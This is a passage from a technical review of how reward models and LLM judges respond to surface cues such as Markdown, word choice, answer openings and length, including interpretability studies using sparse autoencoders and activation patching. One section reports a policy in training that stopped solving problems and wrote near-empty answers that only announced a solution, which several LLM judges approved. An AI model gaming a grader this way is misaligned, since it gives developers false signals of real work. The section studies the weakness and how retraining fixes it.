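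They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They also used a psychology dictionary that groups words into "agency" words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and "communion" words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Among the same ten reward models, when prompts asked for the best thing, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when prompts asked for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

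The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the base models, which have no reward head. Let p be the probability that Gemma gives a token as the next word, and q the probability that Llama gives it. They scored each token as

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The difference of logarithms is positive for tokens that Llama favours and negative for those that Gemma favours. Multiplying by the average probability gives little weight to tokens that neither model is likely to write. For the "greatest thing" prompt, with a 3B Llama and a 2B Gemma, "Freedom" came first out of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" came second from last. The pair of asterisks that marks bold text came last, so the base models also differ in how much they favour Markdown. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

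Christian and colleagues turned these two small models into reward models with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. On a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs, and the gap became small at around 100,000. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that size.

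The "love" and "freedom" pair from the earlier study belongs to a series of reward models called GRM. Two models from that series still differed clearly after more than 630,000 training pairs. Their training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its word preferences, so the difference between them is probably larger than ordinary training would leave.

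The two Skywork models built on the same Llama network showed that training can greatly change how much style affects the score. The follow-up found that the network that training starts from also matters, at least for these words and amounts of data.

### From one token to a full answer

A one-token answer is an extreme case, because no other token in it can affect the score. In a full answer, each word is one of hundreds that can affect the last token's vector. In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, changing one word made the statement false but barely lowered the reward.

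One-token answers are also unlike the text that reward models learn from. A policy in training would almost never write ".assertFalse" in reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, so the order of the lowest-scoring tokens has little practical effect. The highest-scoring tokens matter more, because training pushes the policy towards high rewards.

Christian and colleagues also tested longer answers, though only on the small Gemma-based model, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps single tokens to raise or lower the reward. The best short answers it found for "greatest thing ever" combined "LIFE" or "LOVE" with the asterisks for bold text, and scored above 9. "LOVE" alone had scored 4.59 and the average token about −5.3, so adding the markup raised the score nearly half as much as replacing an average token with "LOVE". Because the search looks for extremes, this result is weak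 evidence about the effect of bold type in ordinary prose. The search also found nonsense that scored well. One of its best answers to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend".

To find out whether a single word matters in practice, a researcher would have to compare full answers that differ only in that word. Neither study did this. Their results point to words worth testing, such as the names of groups, but don't show how many points one of them would lower the score of a 400-token answer by.

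### Training on the first half of an answer

The opening of an answer is a larger cue than a single word, and some evidence suggests that much of the signal in preference data is there. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut every answer in three public preference datasets, both preferred and rejected, to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of its tokens. They then trained a 2B Gemma reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench, where the answers are complete. They later repeated the experiment with SHP, a dataset of human-written answers, in case the pattern came from the way language models write. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

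| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Removing half of every answer barely lowered accuracy, and on RLHFlow it raised it. Accuracy fell when less than 40% of each answer was kept, though much less for the human-written answers than for the others.

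Accuracy shifted more in some categories than in the totals. Training on only the first 40% of the Skywork answers lowered accuracy on chat from 81% to 70% but raised it on reasoning from 70% to 81%. On RLHFlow, cutting the answers in half raised reasoning accuracy from 60% to 84%. It seems unlikely that a reward model would learn to check reasoning better without seeing how solutions end. The two answers in RewardBench's maths pairs often mark the final result differently, so the gain may partly reflect a change in how the model treats that cue.

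Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models for the four criteria in UltraFeedback: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Average test accuracy was 88% with either the full answers or the first half of each, 80% with the first fifth and 71% with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so even the first tenth contains a good deal of information about which answer was preferred.

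The pattern also appeared in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Before this training, an 8B Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval. Training on full answers raised that to 24.9%, and training on only the first half of each answer raised it to 25.2%. The gain disappeared when the model was trained on only the first quarter. The researchers warn that training on shortened answers can improve benchmark results while taking a model further from what people value.

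### Does the opening predict quality or cause the score?

These results show that a reward model can learn a lot from openings, but not that an opening has any special influence on the score a normal reward model gives.

Length alone could account for part of the accuracy of a reward model trained on the shortened pairs. Qi and colleagues kept the same percentage of every answer, so the longer of two answers stayed longer. If one has 300 tokens and the other 200, keeping 40% leaves 120 and 80. The reward model can therefore still learn to favour the longer answer.

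The opening of an answer can also contain its substance, in which case it isn't a surface cue. The paper's example is the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One answer begins by saying 9.9 and the other by saying 9.11, and the rest of each is explanation. A reader who judges by the first sentence is therefore judging whether the answer is right. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its first sentence.

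The reward model's size also matters. A 2B model may be poor at following a long argument and so lose little when the second half of an answer is removed. A larger, stronger model might lose more, but the researchers didn't train one on shortened answers.

Even if the openings of answers were enough to train a reward model, one trained on full answers could still rely on the rest of each answer. Similarly, a probe can detect information inside a model that the model doesn't use.

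One of the paper's experiments comes closer to a causal test. Qi and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write the first tokens of an answer and the original model, from before that training, write the rest. FsfairX, the reward model that slightly preferred the false answer about autumn leaves, then scored the result. For the same amount of drift from the original model, these answers earned higher rewards than answers written by blending the two models throughout. But the original model writes a continuation that fits the opening, so a better opening also changes the rest of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that openings affect what a model writes next, but not how much FsfairX rewarded the opening itself. To find that out, a researcher would have to replace only the first sentence and measure the change in reward.

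### Judges that approve an answer that never comes

Answers that stop after their opening are another test, since no later content can earn the score. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found such answers by accident while training a policy on reasoning problems. An LLM judge compared each answer to a correct reference answer and approved or rejected it. The policy stopped solving the problems and instead wrote answers of fewer than 30 tokens that only announced a solution, and the judge kept approving them.

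The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on five sets of questions. Some sound like the start of a solution and others contain no words, so every approval is a mistake. LLaMA3-70B approved them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These judges are no longer current, but developers widely used several of them to evaluate and train other models.

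The opening phrase explains only some of these mistakes. Averaged over the five sets, GPT-4o approved about 28% of the answers with an English opening phrase and 10% of the wordless ones, so sounding like a solution helped. LLaMA3-70B approved 78% and 86%, so it often made the mistake without the phrase. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false approvals on school maths fell from 88% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question checks whether the reference answer is right and overlooks that the candidate gave none. Removing the question helped much less on broader reasoning questions, where false approvals fell from 62% to 50%.

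Retraining nearly eliminated the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judgments and trained a 7B Qwen model on the mixture. The model approved the ten near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, and no single answer more than 2.9% of the time on any one set. None of the ten had appeared in its training data. Its agreement with human judgments was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, the same as GPT-4o's. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a score of 1 is perfect.

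Most of the average improvement came from learning the task or from the different prompt that the trained versions used. Before any of this training, the 7B model approved 12.6% of the near-empty answers. A version that other researchers had trained on the 160,000 ordinary judgments alone approved 1.1%, though it still approved one of them 11.5% of the time on one set. Adding the shortened solutions mainly removed the remaining weak spots. Those solutions were all openings, and Zhao and colleagues leave testing phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a final check, to later work.

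## Are formatting cues detected in the first layers?

Changing the text and recording the score shows that surface cues matter, but not where in the network the model detects them. The early layers almost certainly detect Markdown, because the asterisks that mark bold type are tokens in the input. It is less clear whether, and how much, the reward depends on how the early layers process those tokens.

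The most direct evidence comes from *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method that searches a trained reward model for formatting features and removes them while the model scores an answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it adds roughly 10–15% overhead to scoring.

### How SteerRM finds formatting features

Sun and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differ only in markup. They had GPT-4.1 mini write questions about code, maths, reasoning and everyday topics, answer each one in Markdown, and then delete only the markup. They removed near-duplicates and faulty conversions from 1,000 pairs and kept 500. A manual check of 50 pairs found no change in content.

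The researchers ran both versions through a reward model and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break down the residual stream at each token. Each layer has 131,072 possible features, of which only a few are active at a given token. The SAEs came from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 256 that covers every layer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. All six reward models in the main experiment derive from that base model.

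One feature in layer 0 fires on double asterisks whatever their purpose: around bold phrases, between paragraphs and, in one example, in front of a smiley. A feature in layer 3 also fires on double asterisks, but in all of its strongest examples the asterisks surround bold phrases.

To rank the features, Sun and colleagues averaged each one's activation over all the tokens of the text, leaving out special tokens such as the marker that opens it. Suppose a text of 100 tokens contains eight double asterisks and the layer-0 feature fires on each with a strength of 5. Its average is 8 × 5 / 100 = 0.4. In the plain version the average is 0, so the difference for this pair is 0.4. Over the 500 pairs, each feature has a mean difference μ and a spread σ. The researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 across all layers and computed

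score = μ / (σ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature scores highly if Markdown raises its activation by a similar amount in nearly every pair. One that fires strongly on code blocks and is silent in other answers has a larger spread, so it ranks lower.

SteerRM removes the ten highest-scoring features out of about 1.3 million in the ten layers searched. When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM sets those features to zero at every ordinary token, uses the SAE to rebuild the vector from the remaining features, and passes the result to the next layer.

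### Where the features are

Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3, and the pattern was similar in all six reward models. An even spread over the ten layers that Sun and colleagues searched would have put only about 30 features in those three, so the features were concentrated there within the range searched.

The agreement between the six models is less impressive than it sounds, because they share one pretrained network and one set of SAEs, and two of them, QRM and URM, started from Skywork reward models, which are also represented among the six. The agreement does suggest that training a reward model leaves the early detectors roughly where they were.

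Ordinary language models also have features like this in their early layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these features were in layer 0, while in the Gemma models they were spread over roughly the first five layers. The double-asterisk detector therefore probably formed during pretraining, before any training on human preferences, and a reward model with no formatting bias might well have it too.

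### What removing them does to the scores

The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in per cent before and after the removal. The wrong answer has the richer style in Hard pairs, and the correct one in Easy pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Normal minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 27.6 → 17.6 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 25.9 → 16.3 |
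| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 12.0 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 22.3 → 17.4 |
| Instruct-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 32.0 → 25.0 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 39.9 → 29.4 |
| Average | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 | 28.0 → 19.6 |

Hard accuracy rose in every model, by 7.3 points on average. Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points, as it should when a model loses a cue that pointed to the right answer. Normal accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, which suggests that the edit did more than damage the models. Random noise pushes every accuracy towards 50%, so it would also have raised some Hard scores, including a large gain for Tulu 3, but it would have lowered Normal accuracy much more.

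The early formatting features do affect the reward. Suppressing them shrank the average gap between Normal and Hard from 28.0 points to 19.6, a reduction of about 30%. The reduction ranged from 22% for Base-RM and Instruct-RM to 40% for URM. Sun and colleagues write that suppressing the features "eliminates format-based differences", so that the models judge on content alone, but most of the gap remains in their own table.

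The rough conversion of accuracies into a correctness effect c and a style bonus s, applied to the averages, gives a similar result. After the edit, the style bonus falls by a third, from 1.08 to 0.72, and the correctness effect falls slightly, from 0.93 to 0.86.

### Why most of the gap remains

Length is part of the explanation. In two of the three kinds of Hard pair that Liu and colleagues built, a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one, which is in plain text in one kind and in Markdown in the other. In the third kind, both answers are long and only the wrong one uses Markdown. Sun and colleagues did not vary the length of the wording in their 500 pairs, so their method had little chance of finding features for length.

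If length and Markdown each added the same bonus to an answer's reward, the wrong answer would get each bonus twice across the three kinds of Hard pair, so fully correcting for Markdown would close about half of the gap. The 30% that SteerRM closed would then be about 60% of what was possible. That share would be higher if length counts for more than Markdown, and lower if it counts for less. Separate accuracy for the third kind of pair would help to settle this, but Sun and colleagues report only the average of the three.

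Some indirect evidence suggests that length accounts for more of the effect than formatting does. Wang and colleagues computed how much weight each training pair should get to improve a Gemma reward model's Hard accuracy. The weights had a modest correlation with the difference in word count between the two answers (−0.23) and weaker ones with differences in bullets, numbered lists and headers (−0.06 to −0.08). Among pairs of nearly equal length, the correlations with formatting almost disappeared. This was a different model and a different kind of intervention, so we can infer little from it about the exact split between length and formatting in the Llama models.

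Sun and colleagues also chose features for Skywork-Reward using 500 Markdown and plain-text pairs from RM-Bench itself. Seven of the top ten features were the same as before, but Hard accuracy rose by 13.2 points instead of 9.2, and the gap between Hard and Normal accuracy halved. They take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on synthetic data, which seems fair. The larger gain is harder to interpret. RM-Bench's plain versions are often shorter, so the three new features may respond partly to length or detail. The researchers also chose the features on the same benchmark they used for the test.

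Ten features may be too few. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of features between 5 and 50 on Skywork-Reward, the Easy and Hard scores moved closer to the Normal score as the number grew, while the Normal score stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. Average accuracy was highest with 30 features.

### A Gemma model and a test of politeness

The method also worked on a reward model from another family, a 2B version of GRM built on Gemma 2. With SAEs made for Gemma, Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal changed by no more than 0.1 points. The edit closed about a fifth of the gap between Normal and Hard. Removing formatting features therefore changes the scores outside the Llama family too, although the published layer counts cover only the Llama models.

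To test a cue other than Markdown, the researchers took 200 plain-text pairs from the maths and code parts of RM-Bench and added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. As before, they then found politeness features using pairs of answers that differ only in politeness. After they removed these features, accuracy rose to 66.0%.

In a set of 200, that is a net loss of nine correct verdicts followed by a net gain of ten. The result is small, but it suggests that the procedure can find other cues. The researchers don't report the edited model's score on the original pairs, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from ignoring politeness and how much from some general effect of the edit.

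### The same features in different reward models

Sun and colleagues also took the ten features they had found in Skywork-Reward and removed them from the other five Llama models. The table compares this with removing the features found using each model's own activations. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Hard, own features | Hard, Skywork's features | Easy, own features | Easy, Skywork's features |
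|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | +7.4 | +8.6 | −6.7 | −11.9 |
| URM | +7.3 | +14.2 | −5.6 | −11.2 |
| Base-RM | +3.4 | +1.3 | −4.2 | −13.1 |
| Instruct-RM | +6.3 | +8.2 | −3.6 | −14.8 |
| Tulu 3 | +10.3 | +28.4 | −5.5 | −37.7 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that formatting bias comes from representations that all six models share, and not from the training of any one of them. The claim that the representations are shared is convincing, because all six inherited the same early detectors from a common ancestor. But the bias also depends on how much the reward changes when a detector fires, and that differs greatly between models. Removing an identical set of features raised Hard accuracy by 1.3 points in one model and by 28.4 in another. They acknowledge these differences and attribute them to how far each model relies on the features.

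Tulu 3 is the extreme case. Its Easy score fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Normal score from 73.8% to 63.4%, while its Hard score rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. The model no longer preferred the richer style, but it also lost much of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when the styles match. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3 was using some of the removed features to assess clarity or structure. One feature in layer 1 responds to headers and code blocks in software documentation, and one in layer 3 responds to asterisks and dashes in code comments, so removing such features could also remove information about the code itself.

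In four of the five models, features chosen for Skywork-Reward changed Hard accuracy more than the model's own top ten features did. This makes sense if the ranking measures only how reliably a feature responds to Markdown, not how much it affects the model's reward.

### Subtracting the whole difference instead

Sun and colleagues tested whether a simpler method than SAEs would work. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the activations for the Markdown and plain versions, then subtracted that vector whenever the model scored an answer.

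Average accuracy in the six models fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%; guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward and URM developed a strong preference for plain text, scoring about 20% on Easy and 81% on Hard. QRM, Base-RM and Tulu 3 dropped to near chance on most pairs. Instruct-RM did best, but its Normal score still fell from 75.8% to 60.9%.

Sun and colleagues explain that the average difference mixes formatting with information about content, so subtracting it removes both. They conclude that sparse decomposition is "a prerequisite for effective debiasing". Their explanation is plausible, but the conclusion goes too far, because this subtraction is crude in two other ways. First, it changes every answer, including plain ones with no formatting signal to remove, whereas setting a feature to zero has no effect where the feature is already inactive. Second, subtracting at several layers in a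 row removes the same thing several times, because the difference at layer 2 of the residual stream already includes most of the difference at layer 1.

Models can also be edited more gently without an SAE. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes directions found by linear probes. After one such removal, three Skywork-V2 reward models still scored preferred answers well above rejected ones, by 3.5 to 11.9 points on average.

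### What the search could have missed

Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32, because above layer 9 the SAEs' errors in rebuilding Skywork-Reward's activations grew by orders of magnitude. Limiting the search was sensible, since features from an SAE that doesn't fit can't be trusted. But the layer counts can't show that formatting features are rare in the other 22 layers. Within the first ten layers, these features are concentrated in layers 1 to 3.

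The researchers suggest that the SAEs fit the higher layers badly because reward training changed those layers more. If so, the specifically reward-related processing would be above layer 9. This explanation is doubtful because they report in their appendix that reconstruction error and the number of active features in the reward model closely match those in the base model, on which the SAEs were trained. If the SAEs fit both models about equally well at each depth, reward training can't be the main cause of the poor fit above layer 9.

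Averaging over tokens also favours early layers. A detector that fires on every asterisk contributes to the average many times. A later feature that represents the whole answer as well formatted might be active at only one or two positions near the end, so dividing by several hundred tokens would make it look negligible. The reward head computes the reward from the vector at the last position, which in chat-formatted text is often an end marker. If that marker counts as a special token, the search leaves this vector out.

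Shinoda and colleagues fill some of this gap by examining single neurons in every layer, at the last token only. For each of five cues in two reward models, they selected the 500 neurons most positively correlated with it and the 500 most negatively correlated. These neurons were mostly in early layers, except those that tracked word overlap between question and answer in the FsfairX model.

Two different searches therefore found that early layers register simple formatting. But both rank components by how well they track a cue, and fixing Shinoda and colleagues' neurons at their typical values had little effect on Hard accuracy, which rose by 1.9 points in one model and fell by 0.8 in the other.

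### Responding to Markdown and moving the reward

Features that detect something in the text often differ from features that change the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both properties in samples of SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. A feature's input score was high if the tokens that activated it matched the tokens its direction stands for. Its output score was high if amplifying it made the model more likely to write those tokens. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both.

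One layer-8 feature fired on the word "primary". Amplifying it never produced sensible text about anything primary, and when it was amplified strongly, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A layer-22 feature for "hair" steered the text towards hair without making it incoherent. Arad and colleagues found that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

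These were ordinary language models predicting the next word, so the result doesn't transfer directly to rewards. An early feature with a low output score can also still matter, because it can act through the layers above it. Cho and colleagues saw this when they removed single-word features from Gemma models. Removing features in late layers had a much larger direct effect on the output, while removing them in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed.

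SteerRM's robustness checks show that its feature ranking is only loosely tied to the reward. When Sun and colleagues chose features for Skywork-Reward from 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the top ten stayed the same, but the gain on Hard fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. They describe the results from 100 pairs as comparable to the default, which is true of average accuracy (70.6% against 71.5%) but not of the Hard score, which measures the bias. With 1,000 pairs, nine of the ten features matched the default and the gain was 6.8 points. Most of the effect seems to depend on a few features that the ranking doesn't separate from their neighbours.

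However, replacing a layer's vectors with the SAE's reconstruction changes the reward even if no feature is removed. In layers 0 to 9, the average change was between 0.65 and 1.14. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a shift of 0.65 in one of two equally good answers would turn an even choice into a 66% preference. If both answers shift equally, the comparison doesn't change, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether they do. They also don't report a run that uses the reconstruction without removing any features, or one that removes ten random features.

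The 50-pair version can partly stand in for these controls, though its features may have come from different layers. Only three of its ten features matched the default set, and removing all ten lowered the score by 8.1 points on Easy and 4.6 on Normal and raised it by just 0.8 on Hard. Rebuilding the vectors and deleting partly different features evidently doesn't produce the large Hard gain by itself.

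A proper control would remove the candidate features one at a time and measure how much each removal shrinks the reward gap between the Markdown and plain versions of the same answer. Sun and colleagues set out to reduce this gap, but they evaluate their edit on RM-Bench rather than on new pairs made like their 500, which would be ideal for measuring it. Each removal would need to be compared with removing random features from the same layer that are about as active. If removing a reliable Markdown detector shrank the gap no more than removing the random features did, the detector would respond to Markdown without affecting the reward.

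Cho and colleagues used this kind of matched comparison, with random features whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. They also subtracted only that feature's contribution, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result.

Their study suggests that SteerRM might understate the role of early features. With the Llama Scope SAEs, removing a single-word feature usually had little effect on how strongly the same layer pointed to that word. The word's rank stayed within about twice its original value 96–98% of the time, compared with 62–71% for two Gemma 2 models and their own SAEs. Other features apparently carried the same information, so deleting one double-asterisk detector could likewise leave several others in place.

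Even a clear result from the matched control would not show what the early layers contribute to the judgment. Removing every trace of double asterisks in layer 0 is nearly the same as deleting them from the text, so the reward would fall whether the network turned bold type into a bonus in layer 3 or carried the information unused until layer 25. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to intervene at different depths and compare the effects.

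## Does patching show that the first layers drive preferences?

Activation patching can in principle show whether the early layers themselves raise the reward for bold type or only pass information about it to later layers. Nadaf reports that, in one comparison with Skywork-Reward, swapping the output of the first MLP changed the reward much more than swapping any other block, which seems to support the first possibility.

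### Splitting the reward into one term per block

The reward is r = w·h + b, and the final vector h is a sum. For a model with layers 0 to 31,

h = e + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here e is the embedding of the last token, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the vectors that layer ℓ's attention block and MLP add at that token. Multiplying through by w gives

r = w·e + Σ (w·a_ℓ + w·m_ℓ) + b

The reward is therefore the sum of 64 block terms, an embedding term, and a constant. To explain a preference, a researcher subtracts the rejected answer's terms from the preferred answer's. The constant cancels, and so does the embedding term if both answers end in the same marker. That leaves 64 differences, one per block, which add up to the reward gap.

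The model rescales h before the reward head. Dividing every term by the same scale factor keeps the split exact for a single answer, but the factor differs between answers. Nadaf leaves this rescaling out of the projections, so it is safer to treat the resulting figures as relative sizes.

Nadaf computed these terms for about 695 RewardBench pairs in each of two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores into one. The last MLP was nearly always among the largest contributors. In Skywork, it ranked among the top ten blocks for 199 of 200 helpfulness pairs.

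Adding up the terms layer by layer shows how the gap grows. In Skywork, it first reached half its final size at a depth of about 0.90 (around layer 28 or 29) for helpfulness and safety, 0.91 for correctness and 0.93 for verbosity. In ArmoRM, it reached half its final size earlier, at average depths between 0.64 and 0.78, but individual pairs varied a lot.

An early decision is still possible, because these depths only show when the preference appears along w, the direction the reward head uses. An earlier layer could already represent the preference in another direction, and the last MLPs might only convert it into reward.

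### Swapping a block's output

Nadaf also patched the blocks one at a time, replacing each block's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one, and recorded how far the reward fell. The swap covered every token position the two answers had in common.

Suppose MLP 0 marks bold type in a direction to which w gives no weight, and MLP 31 responds to the mark by adding 3 to the reward. Attribution assigns 3 to MLP 31 and 0 to MLP 0. But patching in MLP 0's output from an answer without bold type removes the mark, so MLP 31 adds nothing and the reward falls by 3. Both measurements are correct, but they differ because only patching counts what later blocks do with MLP 0's output.

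The table gives the three largest values for Skywork, in units of reward.

| Rank | Attribution, helpfulness | Patching, helpfulness | Patching, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 0: 30.31 | Attention 11: 15.75 |
| 2 | MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 1: 11.53 | Attention 9: 13.94 |
| 3 | MLP 29: 0.91 | Attention 0: 6.09 | Attention 14: 13.03 |

Nadaf also ranked all 64 blocks by each measure and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For Skywork, the correlation was −0.445 on helpfulness and averaged −0.256 over helpfulness, correctness and safety. For ArmoRM, the average was −0.027, and individual values ranged from −0.282 to +0.125.

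The documentation for Nadaf's software therefore recommends exploring with attribution and checking important claims with patching. *Opening LLM Judges* found that the two methods also agree weakly beyond these reward models, with a correlation of 0.31 across 41 judges.

Nadaf describes Skywork's early layers as "load-bearing", meaning that nothing later in the model can make up for damage to them. This is a much weaker claim than that Skywork forms its preferences in the first two layers, which one might conclude from the helpfulness column alone.

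### Everything passes through the first blocks

Any judgment depends on the first blocks, whether it is shallow or deep. Replacing the preferred answer's residual stream after layer 0, at every position, with that of a rejected answer of equal length has the same effect as swapping the text. Layers 1 to 31 then process the rejected answer, so the reward falls by exactly the gap between the two answers' rewards. The drop would equal that gap whether the model counts asterisks in layer 2 or checks the argument in layer 25.

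Nadaf's patch of MLP 0 does part of this, since it replaces one of the three vectors that are added together to form the residual stream after layer 0.

Early layers also matter a great deal in tasks unrelated to preferences. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set aside the large patching effects in the first three layers of a GPT-2 model, because MLP 0 strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when layers were deleted one at a time, only the first proved crucial. Early layers likely matter so much because the first stage of a network combines neighbouring tokens into representations that all later stages use, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) suggest in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

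Llama 3.1 8B, the model underneath Skywork-Reward, behaves similarly. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) disturbed a small set of neurons in four layers at a time and tested the model's grammar. The first four layers were by far the most sensitive. Disturbing them raised errors by 20% on the rule for words like "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative or a question.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports an even starker example in Falcon-H1, a language model that combines attention with state-space blocks, another mechanism for carrying information along a text. Removing all the state-space blocks in the first third of the network cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, from 56.8% to 25.5%, which is about chance. Removing those in the last third cut it only to 53.8%. This difference doesn't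 show that Falcon-H1 answers exam questions in its first few layers. For the same reason, we can't conclude that MLP 0 determines a reward model's preferences just because they collapse when someone disturbs it.

### An effect larger than the preference itself

The size of the MLP 0 effect is also suspicious. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a patched run's output typically falls between the outputs of the two unpatched runs, so the effect divided by the gap between those outputs typically lies between 0 and 1.

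Nadaf doesn't report the gap for the helpfulness pair used in the patching, but the mean gap for Skywork on helpfulness is 6.4. If this pair is typical, the effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the gap, and the patched answer would score about 24 points below the rejected answer that supplied the activations. The differences between the two answers can't explain such a fall, because the rejected answer itself scores only 6.4 points below the chosen one.

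A likelier explanation is that the patch breaks the computation. Two answers to the same question usually have different words at the same position. Suppose position 40 has "pigment" in the preferred answer and "the" in the rejected one. After the patch, the stream at that position contains the embedding of "pigment" plus the MLP output for "the". Such combinations never occurred in training, and the patch creates them at almost every position in the answer. The later layers may process the result like garbled text, which a reward model would probably score very low.

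Zhang and Nanda show that this kind of damage can mislead. They located factual recall in GPT-2 XL both by adding random noise to the key words and by replacing those words with similar ones. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacement. In another task on a smaller GPT-2, noise made an attention head in layer 0 look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes activations outside the network's normal range.

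Running the patch in the other direction would help to show whether MLP 0's output carries the preference or the patch mainly does damage. In the first case, inserting the preferred answer's output into the rejected answer should raise the rejected answer's reward. In the second, the reward should fall in both directions. Nadaf's software can run both, but the comparison with attribution uses only the original direction.

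The software also has a check for abnormal activations, which measures how far a patched output lies from that block's usual outputs. It would probably miss the problem, because the swapped-in vector is an ordinary output of MLP 0 and only its combination with the rest of the stream is abnormal. The default threshold, a distance of 2, is also odd. For a Gaussian distribution over 4,096 numbers, a typical point lies about 64 from the centre on this measure, so the check would flag almost everything unless the code rescales the distance.

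### Why the last MLP had almost no effect

The low patching effects in the late layers are just as puzzling. Nadaf found that the late MLPs with the largest attributions had patching effects near zero, and suggests that parallel paths compensate when a patch disturbs one of them. That can't be the explanation for MLP 31, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after it, so no later block can compensate. In the example with bold type, MLP 31 had an attribution of 3 and would also have a patching effect of 3. The two figures should roughly agree in the real model too, if the patch swaps the output at the last token.

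Patching may not show that the first layers drive preferences. When two answers differ in length, Nadaf's software matches them by position from the start and stops where the shorter one ends. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its own activations. MLP 31 can affect the reward only through that token, so patching it then has exactly zero effect, however much it normally contributes. Patching early blocks can still affect the reward, because later attention carries changes at other positions to the last token.

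If the rejected answer is longer, the last token gets an output computed for a word in the middle of the other answer. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the patched answers, so we can't tell which case applies. But we would expect a near-zero effect for a block with an attribution of 5.60 if the rejected answer was shorter. If it was, the method produced part of the contrast between early and late blocks, and probably part of the negative correlation.

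### One pair for each quality

Nadaf patched only the first pair for each quality. Patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair on a large GPU, so 200 pairs would take about 100 hours. The p-value of 0.0002 for the helpfulness correlation describes the order of 64 blocks in one pair and doesn't measure how much the pattern varies between pairs.

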